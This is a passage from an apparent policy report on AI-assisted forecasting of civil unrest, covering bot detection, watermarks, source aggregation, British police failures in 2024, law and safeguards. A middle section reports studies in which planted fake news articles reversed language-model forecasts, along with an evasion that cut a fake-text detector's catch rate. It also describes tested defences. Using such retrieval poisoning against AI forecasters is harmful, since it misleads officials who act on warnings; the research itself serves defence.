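Another approach is to judge each account separately, as *Real-time Detection of Content Polluters in Partially Observable Twitter Networks* (2018) did for tweets about Australian unrest, without access to users' full profiles. Older detectors relied partly on clumsy or repetitive wording. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) argues that such wording came from crude templates and disappears once a language model writes the posts, so it uses account data that rewriting a post does not change. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that real operations often use old accounts, and people who join a platform during a crisis have new ones.

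Some detectors score very highly on accounts run by language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports accuracies of 98.5% and 97.5% on two test sets. On the second set, which was about half bots, it caught 99.5% of the bots, and its published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the people. At the same error rates, in a feed of 1,000 accounts with only 100 bots, it would flag about 100 bots and 40 people, so nearly three in ten flagged accounts would belong to people.

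Detectors would probably perform worse on new bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) says that standard bot benchmarks often give inflated results because researchers split the data at random, which can put accounts from one botnet in both the training set and the test set. The detector then only has to recognise a botnet it was trained on. The paper recommends training on older data and testing on newer data, as well as on a different platform. These tests matter because operators adapt. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* cites evidence that coordinated accounts now vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

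### Provenance labels and watermarks

Provenance means where a piece of content came from. Content Credentials, an open standard, attach to a file a digitally signed record of the device or program that made it and any later edits. A watermark is a pattern that an AI tool hides in the picture, sound or text. A screenshot does not carry the signed record, and a platform may remove it on upload, whereas a watermark can survive some copying.

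A detected watermark is useful evidence that an AI tool was used, but a missing one proves little because not every AI tool adds them. A watermark also doesn't prove that an event was invented, since brightening a genuine photo of a riot with an AI tool may add one. A signed photo with a time and place would be good evidence that a crowd had gathered, but protesters in an autocracy have good reason not to attach such a record.

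Source labels also need checking by something other than the forecasting model. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave fake news articles to forecasting systems built on language models. They labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the archive. The fakes shifted the forecasts by about 21 percentage points whichever label they carried.

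Lu and Zhang then allowed only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers. This completely blocked fakes from unknown websites and didn't change accuracy when there were no fakes. But fakes that carried the name of an allowed publisher still had their full effect. A list of trusted publishers therefore works only if the system can verify that an article really came from the publisher, for example through a signed feed or a direct connection to the publisher's website. Checking who is behind an account also has drawbacks. Schroeder and colleagues note that proof-of-human schemes exclude millions of people without formal identity documents, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

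### Detectors of AI-made content

Some detectors of AI-written text measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Lu and Zhang set such a detector at a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles, and it caught all of their fakes. After they made a small change to how the model wrote the fakes, the detector caught 31%, and those it missed still had most of their effect.

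Language models are bad at judging whether a news story is true. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked four recent models whether single passages of news were fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. They could not look up events that happened after their training ended, so they had trouble telling real news from invented news.

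Detectors for AI-made pictures, video and sound learn from examples made with known tools, so developers have to update them when new tools appear. Even a perfect detector would only identify AI-made content, and a forecaster needs to know whether an announced protest is real. A system that deleted all AI-made text could remove a teachers' union's chatbot-written announcement of a real march and keep a false one that someone typed by hand.

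### Counting clusters instead of posts

Operators can also group nearly identical posts and count each group once. A thousand copies of one fake video then add one to the count, no matter who shared them.

The software has to recognise the copies, which is difficult when people crop or edit them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) matched altered copies of images and found 64% of the duplicates, but only 48% when it included near-duplicates. Software that missed half of 1,000 altered copies could still count about 500. Copied text is also hard to recognise once each account uses its own wording, and grouping posts by meaning creates another problem. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, where one model wrote for every channel, ordinary posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as in the real data. If more people write their posts with the same few AI tools, it will become harder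 to tell 1,000 people who agree from one person with 1,000 accounts.

Counting each group once also throws away useful information, such as whether 5 people or 5,000 shared a call to march. A compromise is to score each group by the base-10 logarithm of its number of accounts. Ten accounts count as 1, a hundred as 2 and a thousand as 3, so each extra point requires ten times as many accounts. A large campaign can still move the forecast, but it needs many more accounts to do so.

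### Combining sources so that no single feed dominates

Suppose a system estimates the probability of unrest in a city this week separately from each of five types of source, and fake posts push the social media estimate from 10% to 90%.

| Source | Before the fake posts | After the fake posts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8% | 8% |
| Prices and exchange rates | 9% | 9% |
| Organisers' announcements | 10% | 10% |
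| Social media | 10% | 90% |
| Web searches | 12% | 12% |
| **Mean** | **9.8%** | **25.8%** |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** |

The mean more than doubles, so a city that deploys extra police at 20% would now deploy them. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 10%, and would stay there even if the social media reading were 99%.

The median protects the forecast only while most sources are unaffected by manipulation. A viral fake can get into the news, and people who see it may search for more information. If news rose to 70% and web searches to 60%, the readings would be 9%, 10%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the median would rise to 60%. Operators therefore need to know where each source gets its information, so that they can combine sources that react to the same videos into one reading.

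The median can also miss real unrest. Suppose a real video of police beating a student is spreading, thousands of people are angry, and a riot will start tonight. The news has not yet covered it, nobody has announced a march, and prices have not changed. The five readings are again 8%, 9%, 10%, 90% and 12%, so the median is again 10%, as it was for the fake outbreak. A viral fake would be most likely to cause this sudden, spontaneous kind of unrest. Social media can help detect real unrest, and EMBERS lost a third of its recall without it.

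No formula can distinguish the fake from the riot using only the five numbers, because they are identical in both cases. The mean is too high for the fake and too low for the riot, while the median is accurate only for the fake. Operators need a record of how often unrest followed when only social media spiked. If that happened on 50 earlier days and unrest followed on 10 of them, the best forecast is 20%. Operators would have to keep updating this figure as fakes become more common. Looking for another kind of evidence is a more useful response to a lone spike.

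### Checking against signals that are costly to fake

Muthiah and colleagues argue that a government learns more from protests than from opinion polls, because answering a poll takes almost no effort, while protesters spend time and effort and can be identified. The same reasoning applies to evidence that a protest is coming. A strike ballot, an application to close a road or an order for 40 coaches takes money, a real name or many people's cooperation, so people can fake these things, but not thousands of times an hour. A reporter can also visit the square to see whether anyone is building a stage.

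Suppose someone had phoned a local reporter on each of the 50 days when only social media spiked, and the reporter had confirmed 8 of the 10 real cases and wrongly confirmed 4 of the 40 others. The chance of unrest would be 8 out of 12, or 67%, after a confirmation and 2 out of 38, or about 5%, without one. The calls would replace a single, unhelpful forecast of 20% with two forecasts that warrant different responses.

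Checks that rely on reporters work less well where there are few of them. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that even ACLED's event records undercount events in countries with less media access. A system that required a reporter's confirmation would miss more unrest in these countries, so they would look calmer than they are. Similarly, if a protest entered the event record only when two outlets had their own staff there, the record would exclude most events that never happened, but also real protests in small towns.

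Checks also take time, and there is little time when a riot starts within hours of a video. Officials can usually respond quickly, but they may have an interest in the answer, as the police did in Ujjain. Reporters, union branches, shopkeepers and hospital staff have different interests, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a single official statement.

### When a language model reads polluted news

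Language-model forecasters search the news before they answer, so anyone who can publish an article may be able to influence them. Lu and Zhang tested this on 500 past questions from ForecastBench, with an archive of 17.4 million news articles and three forecasters built on small open models. They added fake articles to their own copy of the archive and published none of them. Adding one fake article per question moved 56% of the forecasts it contradicted to the other side of 50%. Running the same forecaster again without a fake moved 12% to the other side.

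With five fake articles per question, the Brier score of the most accurate of the three forecasters worsened from 0.18 to 0.37, which is worse than always answering 50%. That forecaster was more vulnerable because it accepted only articles it had rated as highly relevant. The fakes had an average relevance rating of 5.8 out of 6, against 3.4 for real articles, so a stricter filter removed mostly real news.

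These were small models, and their forecasts were poor even without fakes. Always answering 15%, the share of questions where the event happened, would have scored 0.13. But Zhang and Stadie found the same weakness in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets and similar platforms, about sports, politics and the economy. Putting one fake article in front of a model reversed 82% of the forecasts that the article contradicted on shares, and 74% on the other questions. On politics, the subject closest to unrest, it reversed 88%. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect.

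Forecasters that searched more thoroughly were more likely to retrieve the fakes. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, which combine forecasts from several AI agents that search separately. With one fake in the archive, a forecaster that searched once retrieved it in 17% of runs on share questions, while the two larger systems retrieved it in about 90%. On political questions, the larger systems reversed 63% and 74% of the forecasts that had opposed the fake's claim, compared with 31% for the single-search forecaster. Each archive held only a few thousand passages, so a fake may be harder to find on the open web.

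The AIA Forecaster has a supervising model that reviews the agents' work. In 29% of the runs with a fake story, it noted that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that automatically gives less weight to stories with one source. This would use the concerns the system already records, but they have not tested it.

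Average accuracy can hide the damage done by a fake. On the share questions, accuracy was 48% without a fake and 52% with one. But it fell from 50% to 15% when the fake pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when the fake was right. The forecaster had in effect adopted the manipulator's guesses, which were right about half the time.

Most cities are calm on most days, so fakes that predict a riot would usually be wrong and would worsen a warning system's average score, while fakes that predict calm would usually be right. Lu and Zhang's test, in which most questions resolved "no", showed a similar pattern. Fakes that argued for "yes" worsened the most accurate forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.18 to 0.43, but fakes that argued for "no" slightly improved it, from 0.184 to 0.177. Someone trying to hide a mobilisation could therefore improve a system's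 average score while causing it to miss that mobilisation.

Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences. In the first, the model removes articles it classifies as fabricated. In the second, the system splits its archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median, so one article can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

| | Removing suspect articles | Splitting the archive |
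|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed by one fake, without the defence | 74% | 82% |
| The same, with the defence | 23% | 14% |
| Effect on genuine news | Removed 47% of new genuine articles | Cut the response to a new genuine article by about a third |
| Weakness | Removed only 35% of genuine articles that the researchers had altered | Four fakes reversed 38% |

Both defences stop most fakes, but like the median of the five sources, they do so by making the system respond less to anything new, including a real report of a riot. With both together, the reversal rate stayed at about the level of a plain rerun for up to four fakes, but rose to 18% with 16 altered articles. The combination also changed 29% of forecast decisions when there were no fakes, against 9% for a plain rerun. It works only if the operator owns the archive, because nobody can split up the open web.

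Turning off the search would also make forecasts worse. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that searching corrected models' answers to 41 questions and misled them on 11. In some of those 11, the models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as one relayed on social media, than to a newer official statement. Rumours before a riot are often specific and unofficial too, as they were in Southport.

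### A test that a buyer could demand

A government or aid agency that wants to buy a warning system can't judge these defences from the seller's yearly accuracy. It could ask for a replay test on archived data, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors on archived Telegram messages:

1. Freeze the system and replay a period later than any data its developers used, in the order in which the posts arrived.
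2. Record its skill over the base rate and the share of planned and spontaneous events it catches.
3. Mix in synthetic posts until they make up 10%, 30% and 50% of the feed, and replay the period each time. People independent of the seller should write the posts, and the posts should never leave the test computers.
4. In separate runs, place the fakes on quiet days, in the days before real protests, and in the event record used for retraining, to cover different aims.
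5. Remove each source in turn and replay the original period.
6. Report the loss of skill in every run, and which communities' genuine posts the filters removed.

The EMBERS team had a simple version of step 5, a tool that let analysts remove sources and see how the warnings changed. Schroeder and colleagues propose simulating attacks on platforms' detectors before elections. A buyer's test should use real background posts. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's fully simulated Telegram, the channels were so alike that the meaning detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, even for a campaign it had found perfectly in real data.

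The results for two invented systems might look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill on the original data | 20% | 14% |
| Skill with 10% synthetic posts | 13% | 14% |
| Skill with 30% synthetic posts | −6% | 13% |
| Skill with 50% synthetic posts | −25% | 12% |
| Skill with social media removed | 9% | 13% |
| Spontaneous events caught, original data | 35% | 10% |

System B looks much safer because it hardly uses social media, as the row for social media removed shows. Fake posts therefore have little effect on it, but it misses 90% of spontaneous events. System A is better on clean data, but once somewhere between 10% and 30% of posts are synthetic, its skill drops below the 9% it would have without social media. Its operators should switch the feed off at that point. To know when they have reached it, they would need to estimate the share of fake posts in the live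 feed, and current detectors give only a rough estimate for quiet campaigns.

Buyers should check how well a system predicts spontaneous events separately, because an average score can hide this. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 100 questions, of which 50 have a 50% base rate and 50 are about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would have an average Brier score of about 0.149. One who answered every rare-event question perfectly, but still gave the base rate on the rest, would improve the score only to 0.125.

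If a system searches the web, the buyer should also check whether the search results reveal the outcomes being forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) removed every question with a suspected leak, and its Brier score changed by no more than 0.001. A frozen archive limited to articles collected before each forecast date, like Lu and Zhang's, is safer.

A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to the fakes. The archive already records whether a crowd gathered, so a synthetic call to protest can only cause a false alarm. A fake call that people actually saw might bring them out, as the fake Facebook events in Houston may have done. The test also covers only the kinds of fake its designers thought of, so a buyer would need to repeat it, perhaps every few months, with posts made by the newest tools.

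## Who should run such a system, and under what rules?

A system that passed a buyer's tests could still do harm, because an accurate warning about a march is as useful to a government that wants to stop the march as to one that wants to settle the dispute behind it. The rules therefore need to cover who receives warnings and what they may do with them, as well as the quality of the forecasts.

### The argument over forecasting protest

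Muthiah and colleagues, who built EMBERS, defend it mainly as a way for governments to find out what citizens care about, since elections are retrospective and rarely decided by a single issue. If a government learns early that teachers are about to march over unpaid wages, it can pay them, and the organisers may call off the march. The city would then avoid the lost working hours and the cost of policing.

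But that government already knew it had not paid the teachers. The forecast adds a date and a place, which are more useful to the police than to the finance ministry. The argument is stronger for grievances officials overlooked, such as a small rise in bus fares.

Warnings can also protect marchers. Muthiah and colleagues point out that a handful of violent people can provoke trouble in a large peaceful crowd. Police who expect this can plan a route and keep rival groups apart, instead of having to send whoever is available. The British riots of summer 2024 injured 361 officers. However, extra police can also frighten or anger a crowd.

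Muthiah and colleagues argue that systems like EMBERS could make dictatorships more likely to negotiate a transition to democracy by giving rulers credible information about what citizens feel. They cite theories that dictatorships collapse instead of negotiating because this information is lacking. They also list eight Latin American countries, including Brazil and Chile, where authoritarian governments negotiated a move to democracy without a civil war.

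A ruler who learns of growing anger might make concessions, but could equally decide to arrest the organisers while the crowds are still small. Oswald cites research showing that autocrats use pro-government rallies to protect their hold on power, and they could use a forecast of opposition protests to decide when to hold one. The Latin American cases show that dictators sometimes negotiate, but not that forecasts make them more willing to.

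Corrado Scognamillo, the UN Development Programme official who doubts that models can predict new conflicts, told The Economist that predictions of unrest, "merited or not", will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. False alarms are especially dangerous under such regimes. If police arrest 50 people over a protest that nobody was planning, no protest follows, and the police can say the arrests prevented it.

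Defenders of these systems can reply that security services already read public posts, and that a ban on forecasting would stop universities and aid agencies while leaving the secret police with their own systems. Published forecasts might at least help lawyers, journalists and hospitals prepare. These are good reasons not to ban forecasting, but they don't justify selling such systems to the secret police. Software lets the police watch hundreds of small towns that no officer had time for, so protesters there could no longer count on being ignored.

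Choosing less intrusive data addresses only some of the concerns about these systems. Oswald argues that Wikipedia and Google data raise fewer concerns about individuals than social media does, because they are aggregated and anonymised. But a ruler can stop a march without identifying any protesters, by imposing a curfew or closing a railway station. Some forecasters are also moving towards more intrusive sources. The Economist reports that a "prediction hub" at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich, which will serve the defence ministry, is adding analysis of images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras to find clues in street life, including how protesters gather, hold their ground and disperse.

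Whether a country should run such a system depends mostly on whether anyone can hold the recipients of the warnings to account. The benefits may outweigh the risks if courts can overturn a ban on a march and newspapers can report a wrongful arrest. Without those checks, nobody should supply the security services with forecasts for particular cities and days.

### What British police missed in 2024

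Britain has independent courts and a free press. The second part of *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, published in May 2025 by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, gives a detailed account of what British police knew before the 2024 riots.

Police assessed the national risk of violent disorder as "low" in autumn 2023 and again in spring 2024. In the spring assessment, they noted significant activity around hotels housing asylum seekers. They also noted that people were using social media to advertise events and to share reports of crimes allegedly committed by asylum seekers, to provoke emotional reactions. This is close to what happened after the Southport murders a few months later. Police had much of the relevant information but still rated the risk as low.

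A rating of "low" is also hard to prove wrong, because it has no probability attached. The government's National Risk Register rated the likelihood of large-scale disorder 3 out of 5 in 2023. In January 2025, less than six months after the riots, it used the same score and the same description of the risk.

The inspectorate found several reasons for the failure. The national police risk assessment dealt with disorder mainly as "cultural nationalism". Most inspected forces did not use this category, and many intelligence officers did not know the term. The category covered protest over matters such as immigration and British identity, so it left out people drawn to violence without any ideology. The national team that monitored community tension had six of its nine posts vacant and mostly studied faith-based or vulnerable communities. In one force, a single person was checking reports against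 public online sources and had no time to look ahead.

After the 2011 riots, the inspectorate recommended a central hub to scan public sources and police databases for early signs of disorder. Police chiefs set up the National Police Coordination Centre in 2013 and gave it a small intelligence team in 2020. During the 2024 riots, this team sent all five of its officers to help local forces, a level of support it said it could not sustain. Police chiefs did not set up a national group to coordinate intelligence until 6 August, a week after the first riot.

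Some local teams did better. In Wales, a regional centre was already monitoring areas of high tension, partly because of earlier riots in Swansea and Cardiff. When it learned that the Southport suspect came from Cardiff, it sent officers to likely trouble spots in advance. Essex Police set up a misinformation desk, which found online claims of up to 35 protests in the county and established that they were false. The force quickly told local communities, and in one case live-streamed the supposed location to show that nothing was happening.

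A system that only counts posts might have led police to send units to the 35 false protests in Essex. Police across the country deployed 1,622 public order units for a total of about 40,000 officer-days, or roughly 25 per unit, so sending one unit to each false protest would have taken more than 850 officer-days. However, the inspectorate gives no figures for how often the Essex or Welsh teams were wrong, and the claim that the desk helped to prevent riots in Essex comes from Essex Police itself.

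The inspectorate found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned or coordinated the riots. Most rioters lived nearby, and many had no previous convictions for disorder. Police arrested 147 children, and many children later told the Children's Commissioner for England that they had joined in on the spur of the moment. A list of known extremists would therefore have missed most of the people who took part. This is a strong argument for forecasting by place rather than watching individuals, at least for riots of this kind.

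### The proposal for a fusion centre

At a seminar on 27 February 2026 organised by CREST (2026), a British research centre on security threats, Stephen Campbell argued that Britain needs a permanent fusion centre, which would combine information from many agencies and sources. Campbell is chief technology officer of the DISARM Foundation, which maintains a standard way of describing manipulative information campaigns. The centre would monitor disinformation, hate and signs of mobilisation, and would forecast public disorder. Campbell noted that civil society groups had recorded rising hate incidents before Southport, yet the risk of disorder had been assessed as low.

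Campbell also proposed a scale that would rate the impact of disinformation by its engagement, how far it spreads between platforms, whether influencers amplify it, and whether it includes calls to action. Passing a threshold could trigger a police response, the removal of posts and emergency coordination. He argued that analysts should track behaviour instead of content, because this avoids arguments about free speech.

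This proposal is strongest in its diagnosis that nobody was combining the warning signs, which the inspectorate also found. The thresholds are harder to defend. Anyone with enough fake accounts can push up engagement and spread between platforms, and so could trigger a police response. Justifying a threshold also requires a record of how often unrest followed when the scale reached that level, and the seminar summary gives none. Tracking behaviour still raises the free speech problem, because genuine movements also coordinate their posts, and removing those posts would silence lawful speech.

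Campbell also gave disinformation a larger role than the inspectorate did, calling it a primary accelerant of unrest. The inspectorate agreed that online posts had made the riots worse, but named deprivation, migration policy and falling trust in the police among the main causes. It also warned that accurate information can spread just as fast as false information and be just as dangerous, so a centre that watched mainly for false stories could miss a riot that began with a true one.

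### Monitoring since the riots

In 2025 the government announced a smaller step, a National Internet Intelligence Investigations team inside the National Police Coordination Centre. According to The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts*, its job was to flag early signs of civil unrest. The opposition's home affairs spokesperson accused the government of trying "to police what you post".

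By August 2026 the team had referred 106 posts to local forces for possible arrests, 50 of them in June. The Daily Telegraph obtained these figures through freedom of information requests, according to American Greatness' *British Police Unit Flags Over 100 Social Media Posts for Arrest* (2026), an article strongly hostile to the unit. Also in June, there was violence in Southampton over the killing of a student, Henry Nowak, which The Irish Times' *Tinderbox Britain* (2026) described as raising fears of another summer of disorder. The referral figures don't show whether the team saw the violence coming.

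*Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026), by the campaign group Free Speech Union, objects that the team looks for "protest-related activity", which is mostly lawful. Police chiefs would not describe the posts, saying this could harm investigations, so outsiders cannot check how many were threats and how many were opinions. The coordination centre replied that looking across force boundaries reveals risks a single force might miss. The inspectorate's findings support that reply, but they do not explain why a team that warns of unrest should also pass on posts for possible arrests. Combining the two jobs gives people a reason to see every forecast as surveillance.

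Routine police work also includes watching peaceful groups. In the College of Policing's *Diary of an internet intelligence investigation researcher*, a police employee hears of a possible non-violent protest that evening, scans social media for discussion of it, and writes an assessment of the group's past activity. The assessment may help police to send only a few officers, but it also creates a file on a group that was expected to protest peacefully.

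Monitoring can also extend to critics of the government. In September 2026 the charity Rights & Security International released documents about a Home Office-linked unit that oversees standards in Prevent, Britain's counter-extremism scheme. Smith (2026), in *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent*, reports that the unit had gathered information about people and organisations that publicly criticised the scheme. The unit does not forecast unrest, but its conduct makes it harder to dismiss the fear that officials will use monitoring tools for other purposes.

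### What the law covers

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects peaceful assembly, is the human rights provision most directly relevant to crowds. Governments may restrict this right only under a law and only where necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as public safety. General Comment 37 (2020) sets out how the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets the right. The comment is not binding in itself but carries considerable weight.

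According to the committee, an unspecified risk of violence does not justify banning a march. The authorities need a concrete assessment showing that they could not contain the violence even with a large police deployment. A forecast of a 30% chance of unrest in a city on Saturday falls far short of this standard, because it does not predict what a particular group of marchers will do. The committee also says that monitoring social media to learn who takes part in peaceful assemblies can violate privacy, even though the assemblies are public, and it calls for independent oversight of such data collection. The committee's position does not forbid forecasting, and counting posts per city raises few privacy problems. But officials who use a forecast to restrict a march must show that the restriction is necessary.

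The EU's AI Act mainly protects individuals. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Under the European Commission's guidelines, predictions about places, such as a forecast of a riot in Lyon, generally fall outside the ban. The Act also classes some police uses of AI as "high-risk", including assessing a person's risk of offending and assessing the past criminal behaviour of people or groups. Systems for these uses must meet requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight. A system that forecast riots from the criminal records of a football club's supporters could count as high-risk, but one that used food prices and post counts probably would not.

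The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so the same software could be covered when the police use it but exempt when an intelligence agency does. The Act also does not bind the police in Britain, which has left the EU.

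The Act's labelling duties, which began to apply in August 2026, are meant to help people recognise synthetic content. Companies that provide AI tools must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and the May agreement gave tools already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. These duties do not cover people who make fakes for personal reasons or put false captions on old footage, so a forecaster still cannot treat an unlabelled video as genuine.

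Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can ask the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to public security. Researchers who meet fewer conditions can ask for public data, in real time where technically possible. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. A university could use these rights to study how fake protest videos affect forecasts. Police forces and software companies cannot use them to get a feed for a live warning system, because the data must serve research and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

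Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it. According to the inspectorate HMICFRS, the Act sets no time limit for removal and does not let the police or Ofcom, the communications regulator, remove posts. When the inspectorate reported, platforms had no legal duty to remove misinformation that was harmful but legal. The inspectorate doubted that the Act would make much difference while a riot was spreading. There were 101 prosecutions for online offences linked to the 2024 riots, but only three people were convicted under the Act's two new offences, which cover false and threatening messages. The Act does not regulate forecasts based on posts.

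These laws protect named individuals much better than groups. If police wrongly put someone on a list of likely rioters, that person may have a legal claim. But if a system wrongly rates a town as high-risk every weekend and police stop every coach leaving it, each passenger suffers a small harm and may never learn that a forecast led to the stop.

### Who should run it

Police have the best local information, as the Welsh case shows, and can act on it quickly. But they also have an interest in the results. A force that issues a warning, decides how to respond and then records what happened is checking its own work. Police may also prefer explanations that shift blame away from themselves, as the police in Ujjain had reason to do.

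The British government's plans would concentrate these powers further. A White Paper from January 2026 envisages a national police body that would absorb the National Crime Agency, counter-terrorism policing and other units (NCA, 2026). That body would be well suited to hosting a fusion centre, and sharing information would be easier. But the forecasters would work alongside people who run undercover operations, and could easily be asked to supply names.

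It would be better for a statistics office or a university to produce the forecasts, under a law that defines its task. Police would use the forecasts alongside hospitals, councils and transport operators. The police could contribute their ratings of local tension, but could not request the posts or accounts behind a forecast. If they suspected a crime, they would have to investigate it under the ordinary rules.

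An independent body would be slower than a police-run centre, which matters most when a riot starts within hours of a false rumour. Police would still need teams like the one in Essex for those cases. The independent body would mainly issue forecasts for the coming days and weeks, where speed matters less and outside scrutiny is easier.

### Safeguards

Each of the rules below is meant to prevent a particular failure.

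| Safeguard | What it requires | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate data only | Forecasts cover places, never people or named groups | A warning system becomes a list of protesters or critics |
| Published scorecards | Regular figures for warnings, missed events, false alarms and skill against a baseline | A rating stays at "low" for years and nobody can show that it is wrong |
| Independent event record | People outside the police and the forecasting team record what happened | Officials or developers define their own success |
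| Human decision before action | A named official gives written reasons, with evidence beyond the forecast | Fake posts cross a threshold and trigger a ban or a mass removal of posts |
| Coarser public maps | The public sees regions, not neighbourhoods | Police, rioters or landlords single out a community |
| Audit trail | A log of each forecast's sources, who received it and what they did | Nobody can find out why police stopped a march |
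| End date | The system closes unless legislators renew it | A temporary tool becomes permanent and gains new uses |

The first rule conflicts with the defences against manipulation, because software needs data on individual accounts to find coordinated ones. A separate team could replace account names with random codes, search for fakes, and pass only the corrected totals to the forecasters. It would then delete the account data after a short period, such as 30 days. This would make old campaigns harder to investigate, which seems acceptable.

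Scorecards can be published after the forecast dates have passed, so that they do not affect the events. They should include warnings that officials kept secret. EMBERS, with its outside evaluator and audit trails, came close to meeting several of these requirements. A police force could adopt the same practice without waiting for a new law.

Human approval does little good if officials approve every recommendation. The log should record how often they reject one, and an outside reviewer should look closely at any official who never does. The written reasons should also meet the standard in General Comment 37 and cite specific evidence about the march.

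The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, reduced the geographic detail in a forecast it published on 1 April 2026. The forecast, the first from a newly upgraded set of models, was that fighting or natural disasters would force 304,362 people in Somalia to leave home within three months. The Economist mentions the reduced detail alongside Scognamillo's warning that forecasts can draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people.

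The same method would work for unrest. Suppose one district of a city has a 12% chance of a riot this week, and nine others have 2% each. If the risks are independent, the chance of a riot somewhere in the city is about 27%. A public map could show only that citywide figure, so that hospitals and bus companies could prepare but nobody could use the map to identify the district, which might be home mainly to one minority. People in that district would lose a warning that might have helped them, so local councils should be able to see the detailed version under the same logging rules as the police.

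The end date should allow enough time to judge the system. If it issues five warnings a month that each give a 30% chance of unrest, evaluators need about two and a half years of results to tell whether the warnings come true 30% of the time or only 20%. A three-year term would therefore be reasonable, with legislators voting on renewal after they see the scorecard. Legislators should also be able to close the system earlier if they find in the log that officials used it to stop lawful protests.
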